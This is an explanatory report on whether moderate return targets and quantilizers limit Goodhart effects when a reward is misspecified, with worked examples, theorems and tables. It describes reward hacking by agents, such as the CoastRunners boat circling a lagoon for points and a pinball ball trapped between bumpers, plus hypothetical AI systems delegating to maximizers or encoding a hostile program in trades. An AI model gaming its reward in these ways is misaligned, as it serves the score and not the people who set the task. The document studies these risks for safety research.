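# Do moderate return targets limit Goodhart effects when the reward is misspecified?

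## What is a moderate return target, and what is a misspecified return?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act from numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function, which the designer wrote or trained, assigns a number. The total of these numbers is the return, and most methods push the agent to make it as large as possible. A return is misspecified when it doesn't quite measure what the designer wants, and a capable agent may then find behaviour that scores well but serves the designer badly. A moderate return target is one possible remedy. The designer asks for a middling return, of a size that is common in records of past behaviour, and the agent imitates the behaviour that produced it. Whether this helps depends on how past agents reached their middling returns.

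### Reward, return and the boat race

A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one complete episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is the rule, often partly random, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state.

The standard example of a misspecified reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on this score, which they had assumed would reflect finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit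 other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues attribute the failure to reward shaping. The targets gave intermediate rewards, of the kind designers add to make a hard task easier to learn, and these rewards changed which behaviour was optimal.

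Three quantities describe what happened. The proxy return, U(τ), is the total that a trajectory earns under the reward function the designer supplied, here the game score. The true return, V(τ), is how well the same trajectory serves what the designer wants, on the same scale. The hidden cost is the difference:

c(τ) = U(τ) − V(τ)

If the average human score is set at 100, the circling agent has U = 120. Suppose an ordinary finish is worth 100 to the designer and driving in circles is worth nothing (these values are invented). The hidden cost is then 0 for the human and 120 for the agent. It can also be negative, since a boat that ignores most targets and wins might have U = 60 and V = 110. If the hidden cost c were the same for every trajectory, it would do no harm, because comparisons between trajectories would not change. Problems arise when c varies, especially when it is large for gaming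 trajectories, which earn much of their proxy return in ways that do not serve the true goal.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the same split with the sign reversed, writing true performance as an explicit reward plus an unknown implicit reward. In one test case, a pinball game, a player can collect points indefinitely by keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers. Carey assumes the designer wants a high score without this trick, so the implicit reward is a fixed penalty for every time step the ball spends there. The hidden cost in this game is the penalty times the number of time steps the ball is trapped.

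Almost every proxy has a flaw of this sort somewhere. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. But over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. The practical question for a designer is therefore at which values of U the flaw occurs.

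Skalse and colleagues also sketch a pattern that appears in several experiments. As training pushes the proxy reward up, the true reward rises for a while and then collapses, while the proxy keeps rising. This curve covers the successive policies of one training run, and a moderate proxy score looks attractive on it because training could stop there, before the collapse. For an agent that imitates records, the relevant curve is over the trajectories in a fixed collection, and it may have a different shape.

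### A policy that takes a target

The records come from the base distribution, D, which is the distribution of trajectories in the training data or demonstrations before anyone selects among them by score. A return-conditioned policy learns from these records, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the action from the situation and the return that followed. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models.

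Preparation of the data comes first. For each step t of a recorded trajectory that ends at step T, a program adds up the rewards from that step to the end:

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

The return-to-go at each step is the total proxy reward from that step to the end of the trajectory, so at the first step it equals the whole proxy return. The trajectory becomes a sequence of (return-to-go, state, action) triples, and the network trains on segments of that sequence. It learns to predict each recorded action from what precedes it, including the current return-to-go. Training only minimises the prediction error and does not maximise reward.

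At run time nobody knows the future score, so the designer supplies a target return r in its place. The network outputs an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. A boat that starts with a target of 100 and hits something worth 5 points continues with a target of 95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this subtraction as closed-loop control, since the network receives an updated target at every step and never commits to a whole plan. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in theory, only the latest target matters. Earlier targets only repeat information about rewards the agent has already received, and a network without them performed better.

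What such a network learns has a compact description. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote down the policy that training approaches with unlimited data. Let β(a | s) be the frequency with which the recorded agents took action a in state s, and g the return. By Bayes' rule,

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

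The policy starts from what the recorded agents usually did. It then favours each action according to how often that return followed it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of recorded boats turn into the lagoon when they pass its mouth. No boat that stays on the course can reach 120, so a policy with a target of 120 turns in every time. Now suppose the target is 80, and that 20 percent of the boats on the course but only 5 percent of those in the lagoon end with that score. The formula gives a probability of 0.005 / 0.185, or about 3 percent, that the policy turns in, which is less than a third of the rate in the data. If 40 percent of the lagoon boats end at 80 instead, perhaps because they find the lagoon late in the race, the probability rises to 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18 percent, and the same moderate target produces more gaming than plain imitation would.

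The target is usually high. Chen and colleagues suggest using the maximum possible return to obtain expert behaviour, and *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes very large targets as standard practice in evaluating these models. The usual advice on choosing r, as given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that too low a number leads the agent to imitate mediocre trajectories and too high a number takes the network outside its data. A moderate target is one well inside the range of returns in the data. However, the advice against low targets assumes that the proxy is accurate. If the proxy is misspecified, a trajectory that looks mediocre by U may be good by V.

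Much of the analysis below assumes an idealised policy, which Sam Marks used in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. Given a target r, this policy draws a whole trajectory at random from D, restricted to trajectories with U = r, or with U in a narrow band around r if scores vary continuously. Real policies only approximate this, because they cannot reproduce lucky outcomes at will and because trained networks follow their targets loosely.

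*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with luck using a game with three actions. The first always gives a return of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 or −6 with equal chance, and the third is a bigger gamble that never gives exactly 1. If the recorded agents chose each action equally often, a third of the trajectories with return 1 come from lucky outcomes of the second action. A policy with a target of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) notes that this discrepancy between target and average return disappears in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same result. Text generation is one such environment.

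In nearly deterministic environments, the idealisation should hold best at moderate targets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the average shortfall from the target by ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps, ε is an upper limit on the chance that any one step departs from its predictable outcome, and α is the share of the data that achieved the target. Moderate returns are usually common in the data, which makes α larger and the bound tighter.

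Studies disagree about how closely trained networks follow the target return. Chen and colleagues found that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried, and almost identical on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Yang and Zhang tested the original design and several later variants, and found significant gaps between target and achieved returns, with almost no response to the target on HalfCheetah. If a model responds that weakly, choosing a moderate target over a high one would hardly change its behaviour.

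Two other designs also stop short of maximising. A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches a set level. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced Jessica Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, which ranks options by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution D. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times that of D. Marks likens setting a fixed target return to satisficing, and setting the target at a high percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, to quantilizing. The comparison is loose because satisficers and quantilizers set a minimum score but no maximum, whereas a policy with target r should avoid higher scores as much as lower ones.

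### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four mechanisms behind this, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later described more formally. A moderate target does not affect all four equally.

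Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and the hardest to avoid. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Garrabrant gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but he says the best player is 6′3″ and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. In this report's notation, the noise is the hidden cost c. If V and c are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, each extra point of U adds, on average, half a point of true return and half a point of hidden cost, so U overstates the true return by more as it rises. Garrabrant still advises taking the option with the largest proxy value in this case, and a designer whose only problem is noise gives up true return by aiming for a lower score.

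The hope for a moderate target comes from extremal Goodhart, in which situations where the proxy is extreme may differ in kind from the ordinary situations where people saw it track the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so he would have struggled to play basketball despite his height. The lagoon is another example, since any boat that scores above the best that normal racing allows is not racing normally. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option whose proxy value is high, but not so high that it leads into a domain drastically different from the one in which the proxy was learned.

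Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practising. Garrabrant points out that this problem disappears when one samples a world that already has a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce one. The idealised return-conditioned policy samples in this way, so it is exempt, but a running policy acts on the world and is exempt only to the extent that the idealisation holds. The gambler in Paster and colleagues' game, for example, copies an action that accompanied a return of 1 in the selected records, but taking the action does not guarantee that return.

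Adversarial Goodhart occurs when optimising for a proxy gives others a reason to make their own aims coincide with it, as when aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. A moderate target does little to prevent this, because someone who contributes trajectories to the data and knows the target can aim for exactly that score, and a middling score is probably easier to hit than a record one.

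With honest data and a policy that samples faithfully, the regressional and extremal effects remain, and both concern the way hidden cost changes with the score. Since V = U − c, the average true return among base trajectories with proxy return r is

E[V | U = r] = r − E[c | U = r]

The left side, plotted against r, is the true-return curve. Raising the target by a point increases the average true return as long as the average hidden cost rises by less than a point, so a lower target is better only where the hidden cost rises faster than r. Whether moderate targets help therefore depends on how the average hidden cost among trajectories with U = r changes with r.

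## Why were quantilizers proposed for misspecified rewards?

A designer who knew how hidden harm changes with the score could use that relationship to choose the best target. Designers seldom know this, because they can usually fix a flaw once they locate it. Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), intended the quantilizer for designers who trust the proxy on ordinary behaviour but can't say where it fails.

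Taylor's motivating example, as MIRI relates it, is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. MIRI adds an AI system that is meant to cure cancer but could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. If the base distribution D describes what people tend to do, this plan has almost no probability under D, so a quantilizer will rarely choose it, even if it scores highest on the proxy.

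### The cost bound

Taylor set out the argument in a paper and several forum posts in 2015 and 2016. It concerns choosing among actions, each of which may be a whole trajectory, and it has two premises. The first is that the proxy is accurate on average over D, so the average hidden cost there is at most some number k. The second is that the designer knows nothing else about the errors and should therefore plan for the worst arrangement of them that k allows. Assume for now that the proxy also never understates an action's worth, so c is never negative.

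A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q of D and scales up what remains until the probabilities add to 1. An action that survives now has probability D(a)/q, a discarded action has probability 0, and an action right at the cutoff falls somewhere between. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by the hidden cost and adding up over all actions gives

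E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) ≤ k/q

and, because V = U − c,

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

*Embedded Agency* (2019) reaches the same bound by considering the worst case, in which all the overestimation is in the top-scoring actions. A designer can also use the formula to choose q, by dividing k by the largest acceptable expected hidden cost.

The boat race, again with invented numbers, illustrates the bound. Suppose 1 percent of the recorded boats circle in the lagoon, with a proxy return of 120 and a true return of 0, and the other boats have no hidden cost. The average hidden cost k is then 1.2. If the average proxy return across all boats is 100, plain imitation gives an average true return of 98.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top tenth of boats by proxy return. All the circling boats score high enough to be in that group and make up a tenth of it, so the expected hidden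 cost is 12, which equals k/q. If the top tenth has an average proxy return of 115, its average true return is 103, a little better than imitation. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks only circling boats, so the average true return is 0.

Lowering q therefore raises both the proxy return and the possible hidden harm, and the best value depends on how steeply the proxy return climbs. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) covers the extremes. If scores barely differ across D, imitation has the best guarantee, because selecting for high scores risks more harm with almost no gain in return. Shrinking q towards zero is worthwhile only if the average score of the top fraction grows faster than 1/q, which Carey regards as pathological. Taylor also allows the agent to do nothing. If inaction is worth 0, the agent should act only when E_Q[U] − k/q is positive.

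A maximizer has no such bound. An action with probability p under D can have a hidden cost as large as k/p. For example, a trajectory that occurs once in a million could have a hidden cost of 1.2 million points without raising the average under D above 1.2. The maximizer takes whatever scores highest, however rare, and if that behaviour never occurs under D, k doesn't limit its hidden cost at all.

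### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that, under these premises, no other rule improves on the quantilizer. For any rule S for choosing actions, let a* be the action with the largest ratio S(a)/D(a). In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on a*, with c(a*) = k/D(a*) and zero everywhere else. The average over D is still k, as the premise requires, but the expected hidden cost under S is k × S(a*)/D(a*). The guarantee a designer can give about a rule's hidden cost therefore depends only on that largest ratio.

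To keep the ratio at or below 1/q, a designer can give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. A q-quantilizer maximizes proxy return within this limit by giving the best-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add to 1.

The proof assumes nothing about where the proxy reward is wrong. In the worst case, the errors could be anywhere, so a very high score is no more suspect than a good one, and the quantilizer keeps the very top of the distribution. Someone who believes that proxies fail mainly at extreme scores has information that the theorem doesn't use.

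The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on randomness. Carey points out that many methods that combine imitation with optimisation still choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of the two objectives. When actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under D, so these methods have no guarantee either.

Tom Everitt and colleagues used randomness in the same way in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), but counted corrupt states instead of bounding an average error. In the simplest version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most n of the N states show a corrupt reward. For any threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states show a reward of δ or more. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those showing at least δ, and stays there. In the worst case, every corrupt state shows at least δ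 but has a true reward of 0, and the agent picks one of these with probability at most n/((1 − δ)N).

The threshold with the best guarantee is δ = 1 − √(n/N), which ensures an average true reward of at least (1 − √(n/N))² per step. If 1 percent of states are corrupt (n/N = 0.01), the agent should accept any state that scores at least 0.9, and it will average at least 0.81. If a quarter are corrupt, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the guarantee to 0.25. The best threshold falls as corruption increases, but the agent never rejects a state because its score is too high.

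### When the proxy can also understate

So far we have assumed that the hidden cost is never negative. If the proxy sometimes understates an action's true value, large errors can cancel out and leave a small average over D. A quantilizer may then keep the actions with hidden costs and drop those with hidden merits. Taylor knew of this problem, and MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In one post, Taylor avoids the cancellation by defining k as the average absolute error. The bound then holds whether the errors are positive or negative, but k may be large.

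Carey keeps the signed average and asks what else the designer would need to know. In Carey's "robust reward problem", the designer looks for the rule with the highest guaranteed true return across all patterns of error whose average hidden cost under D is at most k. Carey's reason for this limit is that a teacher may leave things out of the reward function but must then show them in the demonstrations.

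Suppose first that the proxy can overstate without limit but understates by at most m points. Then c + m is never negative, and the earlier derivation applies to it. Its average over D is at most k + m, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (k + m)/q. Subtracting m again gives

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − ((1 − q)/q) m

Carey shows that quantilizers still have the best guarantee in this case, if imitation counts as the quantilizer with q = 1. However, with q = 0.1, each point of possible understatement lowers the guarantee by nine points.

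The table shows guaranteed average true returns in Carey's cases. It reuses the boat scores, which average 100 for imitation, 115 for the quantilizer and 120 for the maximizer, and keeps k at 1.2. The maximizer may choose behaviour that is not in the records.

| What the designer knows about the proxy | Imitation | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never understates, may overstate without limit | 98.8 | 103 | none |
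| Understates by at most 10, may overstate without limit | 98.8 | 13 | none |
| Overstates by at most 10, may understate without limit | 98.8 | 105 | 110 |
| No limit in either direction | 98.8 | none | none |

Quantilization loses its advantage when overstatement has a limit and understatement has none. The quantilizer never picks low-scoring actions, so in the worst case their true values are far above their scores. This balances the average over D even if every action the quantilizer does pick is overstated by the full 10 points. The maximizer loses the same 10 points but starts from a higher score. As stated, Carey's theorem for this case caps every rule at the lower of the maximizer's and the imitator's guarantees. The proof supports only a cap at the higher of the two, but that is enough to conclude that a designer should either maximise or imitate. If the limit were 120 points instead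 of 10, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to 0 and imitation would be the better choice.

If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating D has a guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than D does and another less often. Suppose the first action has a hidden harm and the second has a hidden benefit that cancels it out on average over D. Increasing both together leaves the average over D unchanged but makes the rule arbitrarily bad.

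Which case applies depends on the task. In the boat race and the pinball game, the designer can point to a trick that earns undeserved points, and the proxy plausibly rarely understates the true reward by much. For a fully general, autonomous task, Carey thinks it is more apt to assume unbounded errors in both directions, because the demonstrated actions could have complex effects far into the future. Carey thinks quantilization could be useful for tasks between these two cases, where performing somewhat better than a person is enough, the reward function and the demonstrations together capture everything important, and the agent won't lose large benefits that people were producing unnoticed. Carey's experiments only partly matched these theorems.

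### Where a trustworthy base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected it, whereas a search for the best-looking apple might turn up only bad ones. The comparison assumes that the heap is mostly sound. The paper also asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the average error, and it warns that someone could keep adjusting q, with each step seeming to improve performance, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

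The options a quantilizer samples from may already exploit the proxy. The discussion under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that picks a new teacher at random from those above some performance threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake, but one participant notes that this isn't guaranteed, because every teacher might be exploiting the measure as far as possible. Recorded trajectories have the same problem if they come from agents that were already pursuing the proxy. If 30 percent of the recorded boats circle in the lagoon, k is 36, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only circling boats.

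Estimating k is hard because rare disasters seldom appear in a sample. Suppose a trajectory that occurs once in a million has a hidden cost of 1.2 million. A designer who carefully checks 1,000 trajectories will miss it 99.9 percent of the time and conclude that the average hidden cost is zero.

D also affects what an agent builds. A satisficer might reach its required score by building a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to meet a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, because it won't often delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unusual under D. *Embedded Agency* replies, in effect, that a quantilizer still has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it improves itself or designs a successor. Both points seem right. The factor 1/q limits how much more often the agent builds a maximizer than D does. This is reassuring only if the people or programs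 behind D rarely build one.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, an index of forum posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An approximate version is simple to build by drawing several samples from a model of human behaviour and keeping the best, but it is much harder to know that the model's ordinary output is safe.

### Does the quantilizer gain anything over its base distribution?

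Adam Jermyn considers a quantilizer of that simple kind in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) and doubts that it is worth having. Jermyn imagines telling a language model trained on human writing that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, then asking it how it will proceed. The quantilizer draws 1/q answers and returns the one that scores best.

With a single draw, the answer is about as good as a random well-meaning person's. Such a person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. With more draws, the quantilizer can reach answers that are rarer under D. One of these might come from a better biologist than any now alive, or from an extremely capable living biologist on the best day of their life, but it might also come from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. In Jermyn's view, the quantilizer becomes more powerful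 only by becoming more dangerous. Taking more draws is also an inefficient way to gain power, since 1,000 draws provide only about ten bits of selection, and the same compute might do more in a larger model.

One commenter answered that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that doesn't imitate at all, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and that nobody should expect it to be safer than the model it samples from. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the danger that the training distribution is unsafe from the start, and suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to avoid repeated sampling.

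Another reply held that the guarantee depends on each action's hidden cost having an upper limit. Jermyn agreed and was sceptical that useful limits exist. The theorems above do not require this limit. Taylor's bound allows a single action to have any hidden cost, provided the average over D stays below k, and Carey's extension instead needs a limit on how far the proxy can understate the true reward. Jermyn's scepticism about useful limits can still apply to k.

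Jermyn's trade-off is real, and Taylor's bound expresses it. If one answer in a million under D is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns a catastrophic answer with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Whether this risk is tolerable depends on the size of the catastrophe and on whether the top 1 percent of answers are good enough for the task. The quantilizer is clearly better than a maximizer, which might return the catastrophic answer every time. It is better than plain imitation only when a modest improvement in the score is worth a proportionate increase in risk.

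Prompts raise the same issue, because asking for something unusual is already a form of selection. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) treats a text generator such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose q equals the likelihood that a person would write the prompt. This likelihood is very small for most prompts, so the guarantee is very weak. Asking for an answer from an extremely capable person may therefore remove much of the protection before any ranking takes place.

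A quantilizer is even easier to build when the data include a score for every trajectory, because the designer can condition the model on a high percentile of past returns, as in Marks's comparison.

### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

A LessWrong contributor raised a different objection in 2021, arguing that a quantilizer is effectively a maximizer with a limit on its output. The limit is about log2(1/q) bits, which is between six and seven bits for q = 0.01 and about twenty for q = 0.000001.

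A strategy that takes n bits to describe makes up roughly one in 2ⁿ of all random strategies, so a quantilizer that selects at about this level does at least as well as the best strategy of that length. Conversely, the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries in a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies will usually include one from the top 2⁻ⁿ. A maximizer can specify that entry's position in only about n bits and then carry out the strategy. MIRI researchers had already considered making AI systems safe by restricting their input and output and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so the critic counted quantilizers as a failure too.

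How much a few bits of selection can achieve depends on the distribution they select from. Under a distribution of random motor commands, a humanoid robot that should make coffee will almost always twitch on the floor, and only a minuscule q would produce any coffee. If people instead steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of their attempts should do better than their average with only two bits of selection. Two bits are far too few to produce a dangerous plan that no person would carry out.

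Taylor's guarantee also still holds under the equivalence when the list of strategies comes from D. A maximizer that picks the best of N random draws can return an action a only if a is among the draws, which has probability at most N × D(a). Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most Nk, which for N = 1/q is the same limit as before. A maximizer that can use its bits to write any program has no such limit. The objection is strongest for a quantilizer over random strategies, which few people would want to use.

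### Many choices in a row

Taylor recognised that the guarantee weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and D is uniform. If the agent quantilizes the pair of games together with q = 1/8, it picks at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and its expected hidden cost is at most 8 times that of D. If it quantilizes each game separately with the same q, both numbers are always at least 0.875. These pairs make up only 1/64 of D, so if only they carry hidden cost, the expected hidden cost is 64 times that of D. For T separate choices the factor is (1/q)^T, or ten billion for ten choices at q = 0.1.

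One solution is to assume that the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs for each choice. Each of these grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so their total does too. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) extends this approach to environments where each action affects the next situation. It represents the unknown cost as a penalty term in the reward function and gives an efficient algorithm.

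Taylor warned that adding up the costs of individual actions may be dangerous. In his example, a trading program buys or sells one share of Google every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. No single trade is unusual, since D buys or sells with equal chance, but the sequence could encode a hostile AI, so nearly all the cost would come from the pattern of trades.

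A reply in the thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) illustrates the same difficulty with human behaviour. A hundred actions in a row, each at the 99th percentile of what people do, aren't a 99th-percentile policy, and they soon lead to situations outside the distribution. The idealised return-conditioned policy avoids this compounding because it selects once, among whole trajectories. If a share α of D has the target return, the policy multiplies the probability of each trajectory in that share by 1/α, whatever its length.

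## When does a moderate target yield more true value than a high one?

Given a target of r, the idealised policy earns an average true return of E[V | U = r]. A moderate target beats a high one only if this average peaks and then falls as r increases. If it never falls, the designer should target the highest return in the data.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model produces one of five outputs, and two proxies score them.

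| Output | Share of base distribution | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. Its true return rises to 0.9 at a score of 0.80, then falls to 0.1 at the highest score. Proxy B overrates the most common output. Its true return rises to 0.9 at a score of 0.85, then drops to 0 at 0.90.

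Wahi also computed what happens when a system samples several outputs and returns the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grows, the average true reward under proxy A rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. Under proxy B it declines from the start, but a target of exactly 0.85 returns the best output every time. A policy that accepts any score within 0.05 of that target returns output a three times as often as output c, and its true reward averages only 0.22.

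Real curves depend on how the hidden cost arises. Simple models cover five main possibilities.

### Ordinary noise

If V and the hidden cost c are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, then

E[V | U = r] = r × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(c))

With equal variances, this is r/2, as in the earlier bell-curve example of regressional Goodhart. Lowering the target from 4 to 2 halves the overstatement, from 2 to 1, but also halves the average true return. A designer who only wants an accurate forecast can keep the high target and correct the estimate, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends when the relation between proxy and goal is known.

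The slope of the curve is still one half among the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal noise, the correlation between proxy and goal within the top fraction of scores tends to zero, extremely slowly, as that fraction shrinks, but this happens because the top scores lie close together. For the choice of a target, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* is therefore correct to object that regressional Goodhart is not really Goodhart's law, since the proxy is as good a measure at the upper end as anywhere else.

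Dependence between V and c changes the slope but doesn't bend the line. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied jointly normal variables. With s for the covariance of V and c, the slope is

(Var(V) + s) / (Var(V) + Var(c) + 2s)

They assume that V varies more than the error c, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. If V has variance 1, c has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.8, the slope is −1/3, and every reduction in the target raises the average true return. But a straight line has no peak in the middle, so with jointly normal errors a moderate target never does better than both extremes.

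More generally, the true-return curve never falls if the error is independent of V and the logarithm of its probability density g is concave, meaning that the graph of log g never bends upwards. Raising the target from r to a higher value r′ multiplies the relative weight of trajectories with true return v by g(r′ − v)/g(r − v). When log g is concave, this ratio never decreases as v increases, so the higher target shifts weight towards better trajectories or leaves it unchanged. Normal, uniform and exponential errors all meet the condition, though exponential errors are a borderline case because the logarithm of their density is a straight line. With independent noise, a moderate target can therefore help only if log g is not concave.

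### Rare large errors

Now suppose the proxy is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. V is standard normal. The error has mean 0, and its standard deviation is 0.5 with probability 0.95 and 5 with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a reward function that works well except where it has a bug.

At a score of r, trajectories with small errors have an average true return of 0.8r. Those with large errors average only r/26, because almost all of their score is error. The curve is the average of these two lines, weighted by how common each kind of trajectory is at each score.

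| Target r | Share with large errors | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.80 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.22 |

True value peaks at about 1.84, when the target is r ≈ 2.8. Only 2 percent of trajectories score higher than 2.8, so the best target is high relative to the data. Beyond it, true value falls, and a target of 5 obtains less than a third of what a target of 1 does.

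Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the general mechanism in terms of tails, the parts of a distribution far from its centre. A high score requires a large V, a large error, or some of each. If both have thin tails, as normal distributions do, very large values of either are so rare that a high score most likely combines moderately large values of both. If both have heavy tails, which shrink more slowly than any exponential, a high score usually comes almost entirely from one of them, and this is usually the error when the error has the heavier tail. In that case, the average true return rises under mild selection and falls under strong selection.

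*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems about E[V | U ≥ t], the average true return V of everything whose score U is at least t. This averages the true-return curve beyond t, so if it falls as t rises, the curve must fall somewhere beyond t. The theorems assume that V and the error are independent. If the error has a well-behaved heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to E[V], its value without selection, as t grows. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

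Some readers of the earlier post objected that returning to the starting point is not bad enough to be called "catastrophic". Its authors answered that, for a trained AI system, such a return would mean the alignment work had achieved nothing beyond the base model.

The invented example above falls under the favourable theorem, despite its steep drop, because a mixture of two normal distributions has light tails. Beyond r ≈ 5.2 the curve rises again, with a slope close to 1/26, and it returns to its earlier peak at about r = 48. That score is more than nine standard deviations above the mean even for trajectories with large errors, and no realistic data set would contain it. A true theorem about the limit can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a target.

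El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared several error distributions. In three of their cases, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error:

- With exponential errors, the curve rises and then stays exactly flat, so above a certain score the choice of target makes no difference.
- With power-law errors, whose density falls as a fixed power of their size, it rises almost to 1 and then falls towards 0.5, the average without selection. For one of the powers they plot, 3.5, and small typical errors, the average true return is 0.94 at r = 1.1, 0.78 at r = 1.5, 0.69 at r = 2 and 0.56 at r = 5.
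- With log-normal errors, their numerical results rise, fall and rise again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable, and in any case the later rise can't last. Log-normal errors have heavy tails, so by Kwa and colleagues' theorem the average must eventually return to 0.5.

If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1, and a high target is the right choice.

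Even a high overall correlation between proxy and goal offers limited protection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that Goodhart effects can start once a designer selects a fraction of options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. This threshold is nearly half of all options at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent at 0.99. Under this rule, selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

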